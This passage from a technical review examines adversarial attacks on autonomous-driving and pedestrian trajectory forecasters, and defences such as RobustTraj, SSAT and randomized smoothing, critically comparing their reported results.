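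These counts show that bad forecasts can lead to dangerous plans, but they don't show how many accidents the attack caused, because there are no results for the same planners without it. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so they could not brake or swerve to avoid a crash.

### Making a forecaster predict a collision

An attacker can also aim for a particular kind of mistake. In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) looked for small changes to a pedestrian's past path that make a forecaster predict that two people will walk into each other. People nearly always avoid this, so frequent predicted collisions suggest that the forecaster has not learned how people move around one another.

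S-ATTack uses PGD to reduce the distance between the pedestrian's predicted position and a neighbour's. To select which neighbour to target and when, it gives each combination of neighbour and moment a weight, and adjusts the weights together with the perturbation until one combination dominates.

The choice of which neighbours and moments to aim at greatly affects the collision rate. The forecaster D-Pool predicted collisions in 7.3% of cases without an attack and in 17.6% with random noise. Aiming at all neighbours and moments equally raised the rate to 44.7%, and S-ATTack raised it to 88.0%.

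The attack increased the collision rates of six forecasters from 7–16% to 59–90%. It could shift each position by at most 20 cm, about the size of the errors systems make when locating pedestrians, and the average shift was 3 to 11 cm.

S-ATTack does not require the altered path to be smooth, so some of its paths may be too jerky for a real person. When Saadatnejad and colleagues smoothed the altered paths before passing them to D-Pool, the collision rate fell from 88.0% to 61.6%. An attack that took the smoothing into account raised it to 72.0%. Jerky movement therefore explains some of the effect, but most of it remains after smoothing.

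### Is the recorded future still the right answer?

Attacks that maximise ADE or FDE change a car's past but still compare the forecast with the original recorded future. That future may no longer be possible, because changing the car's past also changes where it can go next. A small change to an image, by contrast, normally leaves its label correct.

Suppose a car travels at a steady 10 m/s, and the attacker adds an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² during the two seconds that the forecaster observes. At the end of those two seconds, the car is 1 m ahead of its recorded position and moving at 11 m/s. This uses up the 1 m budget, but the driving is still ordinary. If the forecaster assumes that the car will continue at 11 m/s, its error against the recorded future starts at 1 m and grows by 1 m each second. Over a six-second nuScenes forecast, its ADE would be 4.25 m and its FDE 7 m, although its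 prediction is sensible. To reach the next recorded position on time, the car would have to brake at 12 m/s², which is harder than an ordinary car can.

One version of the AdvDO attack keeps the car's current state fixed and changes only how it got there, so the recorded future stays reachable. It raised AgentFormer's ADE by 0.40 m, about a quarter of the rise from the full attack. Some of the remaining rise may come from making the recorded future unreachable, but some may also come from the full attack's greater freedom to find real weaknesses.

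Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) address the problem by altering the car's future path as well as its past path. As in AdvDO, the attack changes accelerations and curvatures, but it continues the altered path beyond the moment of the forecast. This continuation must be drivable and stay within 0.9 m of the recorded route, although the car may travel along the route somewhat earlier or later. For example, if the recorded driver turned left, the car must still be able to turn left.

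They tested this on Trajectron++, a popular forecaster, with 1,024 left turns across the path of an oncoming car, which 16 people had driven in a simulator. Every attack in the table tries to maximise ADE and may shift past positions by up to 0.9 m:

| What the attack changes | ADE | Average acceleration | Average of the largest shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² | – |
| Positions | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² | 0.77 m |
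| Positions, with limits from the data | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² | 0.71 m |
| Acceleration and curvature | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.84 m |
| Acceleration and curvature, with a constrained future | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.15 m |

The attacks on positions produced the largest errors, but no car could follow the resulting paths, which require an acceleration of about 5 g. Requiring the past path to be drivable cut the error to about a quarter of its previous size. Constraining the future path as well cut it to 0.250 m, still more than twice the error without an attack.

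The last figure probably makes the forecaster look too robust. When the attack maximised FDE under the same constraints, it found paths with an ADE of 0.581 m. An attack that maximises ADE should have reached at least that value, so its search must have stopped far from the maximum. The small shift of 0.15 m is further evidence of this. With FDE as the target, constraining the future reduced ADE from 1.059 to 0.581 m, a much smaller drop than the table suggests.

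The correction is also incomplete. The constraint guarantees a drivable future near the recorded route, but Schumann and colleagues still measure the error against the original recording. The forecasts cover only 1.2 seconds, so the errors in metres are much smaller than in the nuScenes tests.

They also propose an attack with the opposite aim to S-ATTack's. The attacker steers into the self-driving car while the forecaster still predicts a safe path. The altered future led to a collision in 72% of cases, and the largest change to the past was only about 7 cm. This is dangerous, but it is weak evidence of a fault in the forecaster, because a driver who behaves normally until the last moment and then swerves may give no warning that any forecaster could detect.

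### Recent measurements

Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, a platform for testing forecasters under equal conditions, used the attack with a constrained future on models trained on traffic at German roundabouts. The table gives the best-of-6 ADE:

| Forecaster | No attack | 0.25 m budget | 0.5 m budget | 1 m budget | 1 m budget, attack built for ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
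| ADAPT | 1.74 m | 1.82 m | 1.99 m | 2.32 m | 2.32 m |
| AutoBot | 1.65 m | 14.48 m | 14.47 m | 14.49 m | 14.49 m |
| Wayformer | 1.36 m | 10.18 m | 10.16 m | 10.23 m | 10.31 m |

At 1 m, ADAPT's error rose by 34%, while AutoBot's grew to almost nine times its original value and Wayformer's to seven and a half times. Yet AutoBot and Wayformer had both been more accurate than ADAPT without an attack.

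In the last two rows, the errors hardly change when the budget quadruples or when the attack was built for a different forecaster. This is odd, because a larger budget and a tailored attack should increase the errors if the attack exploits sensitive directions in each model. The errors may instead come from something all the altered paths share, such as the way the bicycle model smooths them. Passing the original paths through the same bicycle model without any attack would test this. Until someone runs that test, the results are good evidence that AutoBot and Wayformer can fail on slightly unfamiliar input, but they don't reliably show how worst-case error grows with the budget.

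ADAPT's advantage also depends on the traffic. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) compares undefended versions of ADAPT and Trajectron++ under a 1 m budget. At roundabouts, ADAPT's ADE rose only from 0.54 to 0.75 m, while that of Trajectron++ rose from 0.12 to 6.34 m. Most of the increase for Trajectron++ was already present with a 0.25 m budget, as with AutoBot and Wayformer. On the simulated left turns, ADAPT's ADE rose from 1.17 to 2.95 m and that of Trajectron++ from 0.47 to 2.06 m, so ADAPT was less accurate both with and without the attack.

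*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses intersection data to test attacks on three networks trained to predict a car's own path from 97 numbers that describe its motion, its lane and the ten nearest road users. The attacker in this test is not another driver. Ten steps of PGD raised FDE from less than 0.1 m to between 5.3 and 8.0 m, and one step of FGSM raised it to between 1.9 and 3.0 m.

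The attack may change each of the 97 numbers by 0.05, whatever its unit. For a distance that is 5 cm, and for a heading in radians it is about 3 degrees. For the curvature of the lane, measured per metre, it makes a straight road look like a bend with a radius of 20 m. The altered numbers need not agree with one another or describe a possible traffic scene. The errors of up to 8 m therefore apply to an attacker who can tamper with the data inside the car's software.

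## How is min-max training adapted to probabilistic forecasters?

Many forecasters generate their predictions partly at random, which complicates adversarial training because an attack that spoils one prediction may not spoil the next. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adapts adversarial training to such models. Its version, RobustTraj, changes the attack, the loss and the training data.

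### Forecasts from a hidden code

AgentFormer generates its possible paths with a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which makes a prediction in three steps:

1. An encoder network summarises the past positions X as a list of numbers, the encoded history.
2. From this history, the model computes the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve and draws another list of numbers at random, the latent code Z.
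3. A decoder network turns the encoded history and the code into a future path.

Different codes give different futures.

During training, another part of the model sees the recorded future Y as well as the past, and produces codes from which the decoder can rebuild Y. The loss has three terms:

L_total = reconstruction loss + KL divergence + min over k of ‖Ŷₖ − Y‖²

The reconstruction loss is large when the decoder fails to rebuild Y. The KL divergence measures how far the codes produced with knowledge of Y differ from those drawn from the past alone, which are the only ones available in deployment. The last term is the squared error of the closest of K predicted paths Ŷₖ, so it doesn't penalize the model for predicting several different futures.

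Social-GAN, an older forecaster, also combines the past with a random code, but is trained as a generative adversarial network. A second network learns to distinguish Social-GAN's predictions from recorded paths, and the resulting loss replaces the first two terms.

Plain adversarial training of either model would use L_total for both the attack and the training step. Cao and colleagues found that this gave poor results.

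### A fixed code for the attack

The random codes interfere with the inner maximisation. Suppose a forecaster predicts a car's final sideways position as 2δ + z metres, where δ is the attacker's shift and z is a random code with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. If the true position is 0, the squared error is (2δ + z)², and its slope with respect to δ is 4(2δ + z).

At δ = 0.1, increasing δ raises the average error. But the slope is negative whenever z is below −0.2, so PGD would step the wrong way 47% of the time. Averaging the slope over 100 codes would take 100 times as much computation and still give the wrong direction 25% of the time.

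RobustTraj instead attacks the single path that the decoder produces from the mean code. In the example, this sets z to 0, so the slope is always 0.8. The model computes the mean from the altered past, so the gradient also includes the attack's effect on the code. Cao and colleagues call this the deterministic attack.

Using the mean code takes little compute, but it doesn't represent every prediction. Suppose it gives a straight path, while one random code in five gives the left turn that the driver makes. Five predictions from random codes then include at least one left turn 67% of the time. An attack that cuts the share of left-turn codes to one in fifty would lower this to 10%, even if the path from the mean code stayed the same. The deterministic attack doesn't search for such changes.

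### When the model ignores its input

Adversarial training can also make a CVAE ignore the past. Ordinary training doesn't limit how much the encoder amplifies a small change in position, so the attack can make the encoded history very noisy, and the attack changes as the model learns. The decoder may then rely instead on the latent code, which carries information about the recorded future during training. That information is missing on the road, so the predictions become generic.

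Cao and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They gave a CVAE the top-left quarter of each MNIST image and trained it to draw the other three. After training on unaltered quarters, the model drew digits that fitted the quarter it received. After training on adversarial quarters, it drew the same digit for a given latent code, regardless of which quarter it received.

They generated ten images for each of 10,000 test quarters and used a classifier to check whether the images showed the right digit. The classifier's average confidence in that digit fell as the training noise grew. Adversarial noise did more harm than random black and white pixels, and a budget of 0.1 was enough to make the model ignore its input. The small MNIST classifiers described earlier failed similarly under PGD training, predicting one digit for every image.

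RobustTraj counters this in two ways. It trains on the unaltered past alongside the attacked one, which gives the model a stable signal. It also penalises the distance between the encoded histories of X and X + δ. This penalty resembles the second term of TRADES, but it compares values inside the network instead of its predictions.

Forecasters probably don't collapse as completely as the model in the digit experiment. After plain adversarial training, AgentFormer still had an average error (ADE) of 2.52 m on unaltered paths. A model that ignored the past could not distinguish a parked car from one moving at 10 m/s, though they end up 60 m apart after six seconds. Plain adversarial training may have weakened AgentFormer's use of the past, but it didn't remove it.

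### Synthetic paths and the full objective

To protect accuracy on unaltered paths, Cao and colleagues added synthetic driving to the training data. For each vehicle in a recorded scene, they chose a direction at random (forward, backward, left or right) and adjusted the acceleration and steering to move the path that way. A bicycle model, like the one in AdvDO, kept the new paths drivable. They also penalized paths that brought vehicles close together and limited the shift to keep vehicles in their lanes.

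The attack and the training step are then

δ* = argmax over δ in S of ‖f(X + δ, mean code) − Y‖²

min over θ of E [ L_total(X + δ*, Y) + L_total(X, Y) + β ‖h(X + δ*) − h(X)‖ ]

Here f is the forecaster, h is its encoder, and the average covers both recorded and synthetic paths. The weight β is 0.1. In a test on a small model, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the error under attack from 3.91 to 3.76 m. Raising it further to 10 did not improve robustness and increased the error on unaltered paths from 2.29 to 2.57 m.

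Strictly, this is no longer a min-max problem, because the attack maximises a different loss from the one that training minimises. The same is true of BETA, which attacks the margin but trains on cross-entropy. Danskin's theorem therefore doesn't justify the training step, even when the attack finds the exact maximum. The support for RobustTraj comes from experiments.

### Results on nuScenes

Cao and colleagues trained AgentFormer and Social-GAN on nuScenes, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5 m and 1 m on each coordinate of the past positions. The training attack used two steps of PGD, and more steps made little difference. The test attack used 20 steps, by which point the error had stopped rising. They scored the best of five predicted paths. For AgentFormer, the ADE was:

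| Training | Clean, 0.5 m model | Attacked, 0.5 m | Clean, 1 m model | Attacked, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 m | 5.09 m | 1.86 m | 8.57 m |
| Plain adversarial | 2.52 m | 3.81 m | 2.56 m | 6.81 m |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 m | 2.73 m | 1.95 m | 2.86 m |

At 0.5 m, RobustTraj cut the error under attack by 46% compared with ordinary training and raised the clean error by 3%. At 1 m, the figures were 67% and 5%. Plain adversarial training did much worse than RobustTraj both under attack and on clean data, where it raised the error by more than a third.

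Social-GAN showed the same pattern with larger errors. With a 1 m budget, RobustTraj reduced Social-GAN's ADE under attack from 20.15 to 6.94 m but raised its clean ADE from 4.80 to 5.07 m.

The robust AgentFormer still made many bad predictions under attack. Under a 1 m attack, its miss rate was 51%, compared with 31% on unaltered paths. With ordinary training, the miss rate under the same attack was 88%. RobustTraj also reduced the share of predictions that left the road from 30% to 7%.

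The small drop in accuracy on clean data may be slightly misleading because the ordinary model was trained without the synthetic paths. If those paths would also improve the ordinary model, the attacks reduce accuracy by more than the comparison shows. Training an ordinary model on the same enlarged dataset would settle this.

### Smoothing and augmentation as alternatives

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the earlier attack on forecasters, had rejected adversarial training as too expensive and too specific to one attack goal. They noticed that attacked paths speed up and slow down more often than normal ones, and built cheaper defences around this pattern:

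- Augmentation adds random changes, within physical limits, to some of the training paths.
- Smoothing averages each position with its neighbours, either during both training and use or only during use.
- Detection flags paths whose acceleration varies too much, so that the system smooths only those.

Smoothing works best against jagged perturbations. If an attacker shifts three successive positions by +1, −1 and +1 m, averaging reduces the shift to 0.33 m. If all three shifts are +1 m, averaging removes nothing. An attacker who knows about the defence can therefore choose the smoother perturbation.

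Zhang and colleagues tested the defences on Apolloscape against an attacker who knew about them. Augmentation and smoothing together lowered the error under attack by 26% but raised the clean error by 11%. Smoothing paths only when the model was in use lowered the error under attack by 13% but raised the clean error by 28%, because the model had never trained on smoothed paths. When only flagged paths were smoothed, the error under attack fell by 12% and the clean error rose by 6%.

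The detector caught 88% of attacked paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones. If one path in a thousand were an attack, only about one alarm in 300 would be real. Here, a false alarm only causes unnecessary smoothing, but the detector would be a poor basis for emergency braking.

Cao and colleagues reran these defences on AgentFormer under their own attack:

| Defence | Clean ADE, 0.5 m setting | Attacked ADE, 0.5 m | Attacked ADE, 1 m |
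|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 2.10 m | 4.35 m | 7.22 m |
| Smoothing in training and use | 2.11 m | 4.19 m | 6.79 m |
| Smoothing in use only | 2.40 m | 4.43 m | 7.44 m |
| Augmentation and smoothing in training | 2.17 m | 4.14 m | 6.62 m |
| Detection and smoothing in use | 2.08 m | 4.45 m | 7.59 m |

They describe the augmentation as using adversarial examples, whereas Zhang and colleagues had used random changes, so the two versions may differ.

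RobustTraj outperforms these defences by more than its summary suggests. The abstract reports a 21% improvement under attack, and the main text reports 45% for AgentFormer at 1 m. In the table, RobustTraj's error under attack is 34% lower than that of the best earlier defence at 0.5 m and 57% lower at 1 m. If plain adversarial training also counts as an earlier defence, the margin at 0.5 m falls to 28%. The 21% figure matches a comparison in the appendix that uses Zhang's weaker attack.

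### Which changes mattered most?

Cao and colleagues tested the parts of RobustTraj on a smaller AgentFormer with no map and only one transformer layer:

| Training | Clean ADE, 0.5 m | Attacked ADE, 0.5 m | Clean ADE, 1 m | Attacked ADE, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 m | 6.86 m | 2.05 m | 11.53 m |
| Plain adversarial | 2.75 m | 5.44 m | 2.78 m | 9.20 m |
| Deterministic attack | 2.61 m | 3.88 m | 2.55 m | 4.35 m |
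| With the penalty on encoded histories | 2.29 m | 3.76 m | 2.31 m | 4.28 m |
| With clean data as well | 2.23 m | 3.71 m | 2.19 m | 3.83 m |
| With synthetic paths as well | 2.14 m | 3.69 m | 2.11 m | 3.82 m |

The new attack accounts for about 90% of the improvement in robustness over plain adversarial training. The other changes mainly restore clean accuracy, with the penalty on encoded histories contributing the most.

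Two alternative attacks were almost as useful for training. One changes the encoded history as much as possible, and the other changes the distribution of codes. Neither directly targets the prediction error, but training on them gave errors under attack of 3.94 and 4.10 m at 0.5 m, close to the deterministic attack's 3.88 m. A steady gradient therefore seems to matter more than the exact target. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of random codes, because plain adversarial training also maximises a different loss. Fixing the random code during each attack while keeping the original loss would isolate that effect better.

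The smallest differences in the table may be noise. When the model is smoothed only in use, the attack budget should not affect its error on unaltered paths, yet the small model's clean ADE was 2.97 m in one setting and 3.07 m in the other. Unless the smoothing differed between settings, this suggests random variation of about 0.1 m, as large as the gain from synthetic paths.

### How strong was the test?

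Cao and colleagues tested RobustTraj mainly with the kind of attack used to train it, run for more steps. The attack still targeted the trajectory predicted from the mean latent code, although the model was scored on the best of five random predictions. None of their reported attacks averages the gradient over random codes or searches for a perturbation that makes all five predictions inaccurate. The errors they report under attack are therefore lower bounds on the worst-case error.

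With RobustTraj, doubling the budget raised AgentFormer's error under attack by only 5%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The forecaster may have learned to rely less on exact positions, or its gradients may guide the attack poorly. A gradient-free search, like the one Zhang and colleagues tried, could help distinguish these explanations.

The test attack also did not enforce the physical limits on driving. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and its position is recorded every half second. If an attacker moves the last recorded position forward by 1 m and the one before it back by 1 m, the car appears to travel at 14 m/s. A forecaster that assumes a constant speed would then be wrong by 25 m after six seconds. Large errors in this test are partly due to sudden jumps that no car could make.

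In the appendix, Cao and colleagues repeated the test with Zhang's attack, which limits speed and acceleration. AgentFormer's ADE was:

| Training | Attacked, 0.5 m | Attacked, 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.62 m | 3.34 m |
| Plain adversarial | 2.86 m | 3.52 m |
| Augmentation and smoothing in training | 2.72 m | 3.44 m |
| Detection and smoothing in use | 2.58 m | 3.29 m |
| RobustTraj | 2.14 m | 2.21 m |

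Against this more realistic attack, plain adversarial training did worse than no defence, because it lost more in clean accuracy than it gained in robustness. The earlier defences made almost no difference. RobustTraj still reduced the error, by 18% at 0.5 m and 34% at 1 m. These figures are a better guide than the headline 46% to how much RobustTraj helps against another driver, although the earlier comparison with AdvDO showed that Zhang's search can miss strong attacks.

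RobustTraj also has the problem of the recorded future. It trains the forecaster to predict the same future after every allowed change to the past, even when the change should alter the prediction. If a car at 10 m/s brakes at 4 m/s² for the last half-second, it ends up 0.5 m behind where it would otherwise be, which is within the smaller budget. Training could therefore teach the forecaster to treat early signs of braking as an attack. Clean ADE might not reveal this because hard braking is rare, but a separate test on recorded emergency stops would.

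### The planner test

Cao and colleagues also connected AgentFormer to a planner that samples possible paths and replans as the scene develops. The attacker could shift positions by up to 1 m and had to mislead a series of forecasts with one continuous path. The self-driving car collided with another vehicle in ten scenes when AgentFormer had ordinary training, but avoided all ten collisions when it was trained with RobustTraj. In one illustrated scene, the car still crashed when AgentFormer used augmentation and smoothing.

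This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the ten scenes were a random sample of such cases, zero collisions would still be consistent with a true collision rate of up to 26%. Cao and colleagues don't say how many scenes they attacked, and counting only those where the ordinary model failed could miss new failures in the others. As in the AdvDO test, the other vehicles couldn't react to the car.

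### Work since RobustTraj

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published min-max training of newer path forecasters such as Wayformer or ADAPT. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists only a few defences for forecasters: adversarial training with augmentation, semi-supervised adversarial training (SSAT), and a method based on causal inference. The gap matters because newer forecasters can be very fragile, as the roundabout tests showed.

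Most recent defences instead use randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the past path and combines the resulting forecasts. Schumann and colleagues tested it in 2026 with 20 copies. For Trajectron++ at roundabouts, adding noise to the acceleration and steering in both training and use cut the ADE under a 1 m attack from 6.34 to 1.10 m, but raised the clean ADE from 0.12 to 0.38 m. For ADAPT on simulated left turns, smoothing without retraining cut the error under attack from 2.95 to 1.43 m and left the clean error almost unchanged. These results make smoothing a serious alternative to adversarial training, but nobody has compared it with RobustTraj on the same forecaster and data.

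Smoothing can also provide a guarantee, which adversarial training with PGD cannot. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) takes the median of the noisy forecasts for each coordinate. If the ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation is no larger than the standard deviation of the noise, the median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy forecasts for the unperturbed input. The guarantee is useful only if those percentiles are close together.

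*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies that a pedestrian forecast stays within a chosen distance of the true path. In its main test on pedestrian data measured in metres, a forecast counted as safe if its ADE was at most 2 m. AgentFormer's ordinary ADE there was 0.28 m, so a certified forecast could still have about seven times the usual error.

Min-max training has also been used on systems in which motion forecasting is only one stage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, trained two such systems, which turn camera images into a driving plan. Their method, MA²T, adds adversarial noise to the images and to the signals between stages. On UniAD, it lowered the planning error under AutoAttack from 2.55 to 1.78 m but raised the error on clean inputs from 1.08 to 1.28 m. Adding noise between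 the tracking and forecasting stages contributed most to robustness.

For the other system, VAD, MA²T lowered the error under AutoAttack by 0.11 m but raised the clean error by 0.35 m. Under one PGD attack, the MA²T-trained VAD planned more accurately than it did without an attack (0.89 m against 1.08 m). An ideal attack on the plan would never make it more accurate, so this attack, which maximised the combined loss of all stages, was a weak test of planning. The noise also affects images and internal signals rather than another driver's path, so the results can't replace a test of RobustTraj on newer forecasters.

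*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) applies min-max training to driving decisions. A traffic model proposes several paths for a nearby vehicle, and the method estimates a score for how well the self-driving car would respond to each, based on safety and progress. The traffic model learns to favour the paths on which the car would score worst, while the car learns to handle them. Because the score doesn't measure distance from a recorded path, training doesn't depend on a recorded future that the attack may have made impossible.

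## Do hardened forecasters withstand attacks they were not trained on?

The main test of RobustTraj used the same attack as its training, but other attackers may aim for a different kind of error, search without gradients, or alter the map instead of changing how they drive. Image classifiers trained against attacks bounded in one norm were only partly robust to attacks bounded in others, and a few experiments show how much forecasters share this weakness.

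### SSAT and its labelled code

*Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tests a forecaster against three attacks. The ADE attack pushes the predicted path in whatever direction raises the average error. The sideways attack pushes it to the right, as if the car were changing lanes, and the lengthwise attack pushes it forward, as if the car were speeding up. Each attack may shift the car's past path by up to 1 m.

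Ordinary adversarial training gives the forecaster only the correct future path to learn from. The method of Jiao and colleagues, SSAT, adds labels that describe what the driver is doing. An encoder compresses the scene into a code of ten numbers with three parts:

- The sideways intention, which is to go straight on, move left or move right.
- The time gap to the car ahead. A car that travels at 10 m/s, 15 m behind another, has a gap of 1.5 seconds.
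- A remainder for everything else.

A decoder turns the code into a future path. Many scenes have no label for the first two parts, because there is no car ahead or the driver makes no clear manoeuvre. SSAT therefore also controls how the codes are distributed. For each part, a second network learns to distinguish the encoder's codes from samples of a chosen distribution, and the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. Jiao and colleagues fitted the time-gap distribution to recorded traffic, which gave a median of about 1.07 seconds.

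During training, PGD alters one car's past path. If the forecast error then exceeds a threshold, a training step moves the forecast towards the recorded future and the code towards the labels of the unaltered scene. These labels get extra weight if the attack changed the predicted intention.

The main test used LaneGCN, a forecaster with a map, on the Argoverse 1 dataset, where it sees two seconds of driving and predicts three. The errors under the sideways and lengthwise attacks are those in the direction of the attack, and the others are ADE:

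| Training | ADE attack | Sideways attack | Lengthwise attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.17 m | 1.66 m | 3.78 m | 1.43 m |
| Standard adversarial | 3.79 m | 0.67 m | 2.44 m | 1.67 m |
| SSAT | 3.51 m | 0.61 m | 1.76 m | 1.75 m |
| Mixup-SSAT | 3.73 m | 0.72 m | 2.13 m | 1.64 m |

SSAT lowered the error under the ADE attack by 32% and raised the clean error by 22%, compared with 27% and 17% for standard adversarial training. Its advantage was clearest under the lengthwise attack. On the newer Argoverse 2 dataset, SSAT cut the error under the ADE attack from 4.52 to 2.67 m, compared with 3.67 m for standard adversarial training, but it raised the clean error by half, from 0.79 to 1.20 m.

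Jiao and colleagues summarise the reduction in error under attack as 32% to 73%, but under the ADE attack on Apolloscape the error fell by only 26%, from 3.93 to 2.90 m.

Mixup-SSAT trains on blends of attacked and ordinary scenes to protect clean accuracy. Its clean error is about the same as that of standard adversarial training, and its error under the lengthwise attack is lower. Jiao, Liu and colleagues' separate results for each training attack, in *Supplementary Material*, show that blending lowered the clean ADE from 1.85 to 1.62 m when the model was trained on the ADE attack, but hardly changed the clean error when it was trained on either of the other two.

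### Training on one attack and testing on another

Each adversarial training figure in the table is an average over three models, one for each training attack. The separate results show how well protection carries over:

| Training method | Training attack | Tested on ADE attack | Tested on sideways attack | Tested on lengthwise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ADE | 3.76 m | 0.83 m | 2.66 m |
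| Standard | Sideways | 4.28 m | 0.59 m | 3.01 m |
| Standard | Lengthwise | 3.33 m | 0.60 m | 1.64 m |
| SSAT | ADE | 3.24 m | 0.73 m | 1.45 m |
| SSAT | Sideways | 4.02 m | 0.59 m | 2.52 m |
| SSAT | Lengthwise | 3.28 m | 0.52 m | 1.30 m |

Every hardened model did better under every attack than the undefended forecaster, so some protection always carried over. Protection from training on sideways attacks carried over least well. With the standard method, the model trained on sideways attacks had almost twice as much error under the lengthwise attack as the model trained on lengthwise attacks.

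Oddly, standard training on lengthwise attacks protected better against the ADE attack (3.33 m) than training on the ADE attack itself (3.76 m). This could not happen if training had solved the min-max problem for ADE, because the solution would have the lowest worst-case ADE the network can reach.

A short search is one possible cause, but it can't by itself explain why the lengthwise attack was better for training, because that attack's search was even shorter relative to its allowed range. In the supplement, Jiao and colleagues list a PGD limit of 0.2 for the ADE attack and 20 steps of 0.01. Those steps add up to 0.2, half the distance from −0.2 to 0.2. The lengthwise attack used the same number and size of steps with a wider limit of 0.3, so its steps could cover only a third of the range.

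A more likely cause is that the ADE attack can raise the error by pushing the forecast forward, back, left or right. A training step against one direction may leave the forecaster vulnerable to the others, as in the earlier example of two equally bad perturbations. The lengthwise attack always pushes forward, which gives training a more consistent target. The undefended forecaster was also more vulnerable to this attack, with an error of 3.59 m compared with 1.58 m under the sideways one. RobustTraj's largest gain likewise came from making the attack's gradient steadier.

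Random variation between training runs may also contribute, but Jiao and colleagues don't report how large it is. One could test the inner maximisation directly by starting the ADE attack on the ADE-trained model from the paths that the lengthwise attack finds. An error well above 3.76 m would show that the original search had missed stronger attacks.

The anomaly disappears with SSAT. Under the ADE attack, its error is 3.24 m after training on that attack and 3.28 m after training on the lengthwise attack. These errors are 0.52 m and 0.05 m lower than with standard training, so SSAT's labels seem to help most when the training attack is a poor one. Standard training on the lengthwise attack comes within 0.1 m of the best SSAT model on this test, although SSAT is still better under lengthwise attacks.

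A version of SSAT with the divided code but no labels reached 3.48 m after training on the ADE attack, so the division and the labels contributed about equally to the gain over standard training.

The supplement adds two attacks that none of the models had trained on. One maximises FDE and the other the sum of the absolute errors in each coordinate. Both could shift positions by up to 1.5 m. Models trained with SSAT again had lower errors than those with standard training, whichever attack was used in SSAT. But this is a mild test of unfamiliar attacks, because both are designed to move the whole forecast away from the recorded path, much as the ADE attack is, and both had only 20 steps of 0.01.

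### Training on drivable paths

Cao and colleagues trained AgentFormer on AdvDO's drivable paths and, separately, on those of Zhang's earlier attack, which changes positions directly. They then tested each model on both attacks:

| Training | Miss rate, no attack | ADE, Zhang's attack | ADE, AdvDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.2% | 2.34 m | 3.39 m |
| Zhang's attack | 37.8% | 2.72 m | 2.81 m |
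| AdvDO | 35.1% | 2.42 m | 2.54 m |

Training on AdvDO lowered the ADE under that attack from 3.39 to 2.54 m. Cao and colleagues describe this as a 54% increase in robustness, because it removes 54% of the error that the attack had added to the clean ADE of 1.83 m. The total ADE under attack fell by 25%. The training also raised the clean miss rate by almost 7 points and the off-road rate from 4.7% to 8.1%.

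Training AgentFormer on Zhang's attack made it worse against that attack, with an ADE of 2.72 m instead of 2.34 m. Cao and colleagues suggest that unrealistic training paths caused this, which may be partly right, but only about 10% of the paths broke the curvature limit. AgentFormer's random codes probably contributed too, since this was plain adversarial training without RobustTraj's fixed code. Even the model trained on AdvDO did slightly worse than the ordinary one under Zhang's attack, as plain adversarial training had in the RobustTraj experiments.

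The same appendix helps in estimating how much clean accuracy RobustTraj loses. Adding synthetic drivable paths to ordinary training, without any attacks, lowered AgentFormer's clean ADE from 1.83 to 1.69 m. If Cao and colleagues' ordinary baseline had trained on such paths and improved by the same proportion, RobustTraj's clean error at the 0.5 m budget would be about 11% higher than the baseline's, instead of 3%.

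### Training against predicted collisions

Saadatnejad and colleagues used S-ATTack, which makes a forecaster predict that two pedestrians will collide, to fine-tune the forecaster D-Pool. They mixed the original data with attacked paths in which each position moved by at most 3 cm:

| Fine-tuning | Collisions, no attack | Collisions under attack | Clean ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 37.3% | 0.57 m |
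| Random noise | 7.5% | 36.1% | 0.57 m |
| S-ATTack | 6.5% | 14.7% | 0.60 m |

Training on attacked paths reduced predicted collisions under attack by about 60%, while training with random noise of the same kind made almost no difference. Training on attacked paths also slightly reduced collisions on unaltered paths, so the forecaster may have learned something about how people avoid one another. The average displacement error (ADE) rose by 5%.

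This test is easy because it allows smaller shifts than the earlier attacks on D-Pool, which allowed up to 20 cm. Saadatnejad and colleagues don't report how the fine-tuned model performs against 20 cm shifts.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

Randomised smoothing, which here averages the forecasts for many noisy copies of the past path, does not depend on any particular attack.

Suppose a forecaster is 6 m wrong whenever a car's sideways position falls in a band 10 cm wide, and correct everywhere else. An attacker only has to steer into the band. If the system averages its forecasts over many copies of the input, each with random noise added to the position (standard deviation 25 cm), only about 16% of the copies land in the band when the attacker is at its centre, so the average forecast is wrong by about 0.95 m. But the noise also adds an error of 0.58 m for a normal driver 25 cm from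 the centre, because about 10% of that driver's copies land in the band.

In their 2026 study, Schumann and colleagues added noise either to the positions or to the acceleration and steering, which they call the controls. The table gives ADE for the settings that worked best overall with noise equivalent to 25 cm:

| Forecaster and traffic | Smoothing | No attack | 0.25 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
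| Trajectron++, roundabouts | None | 0.12 m | 4.99 m | 6.34 m |
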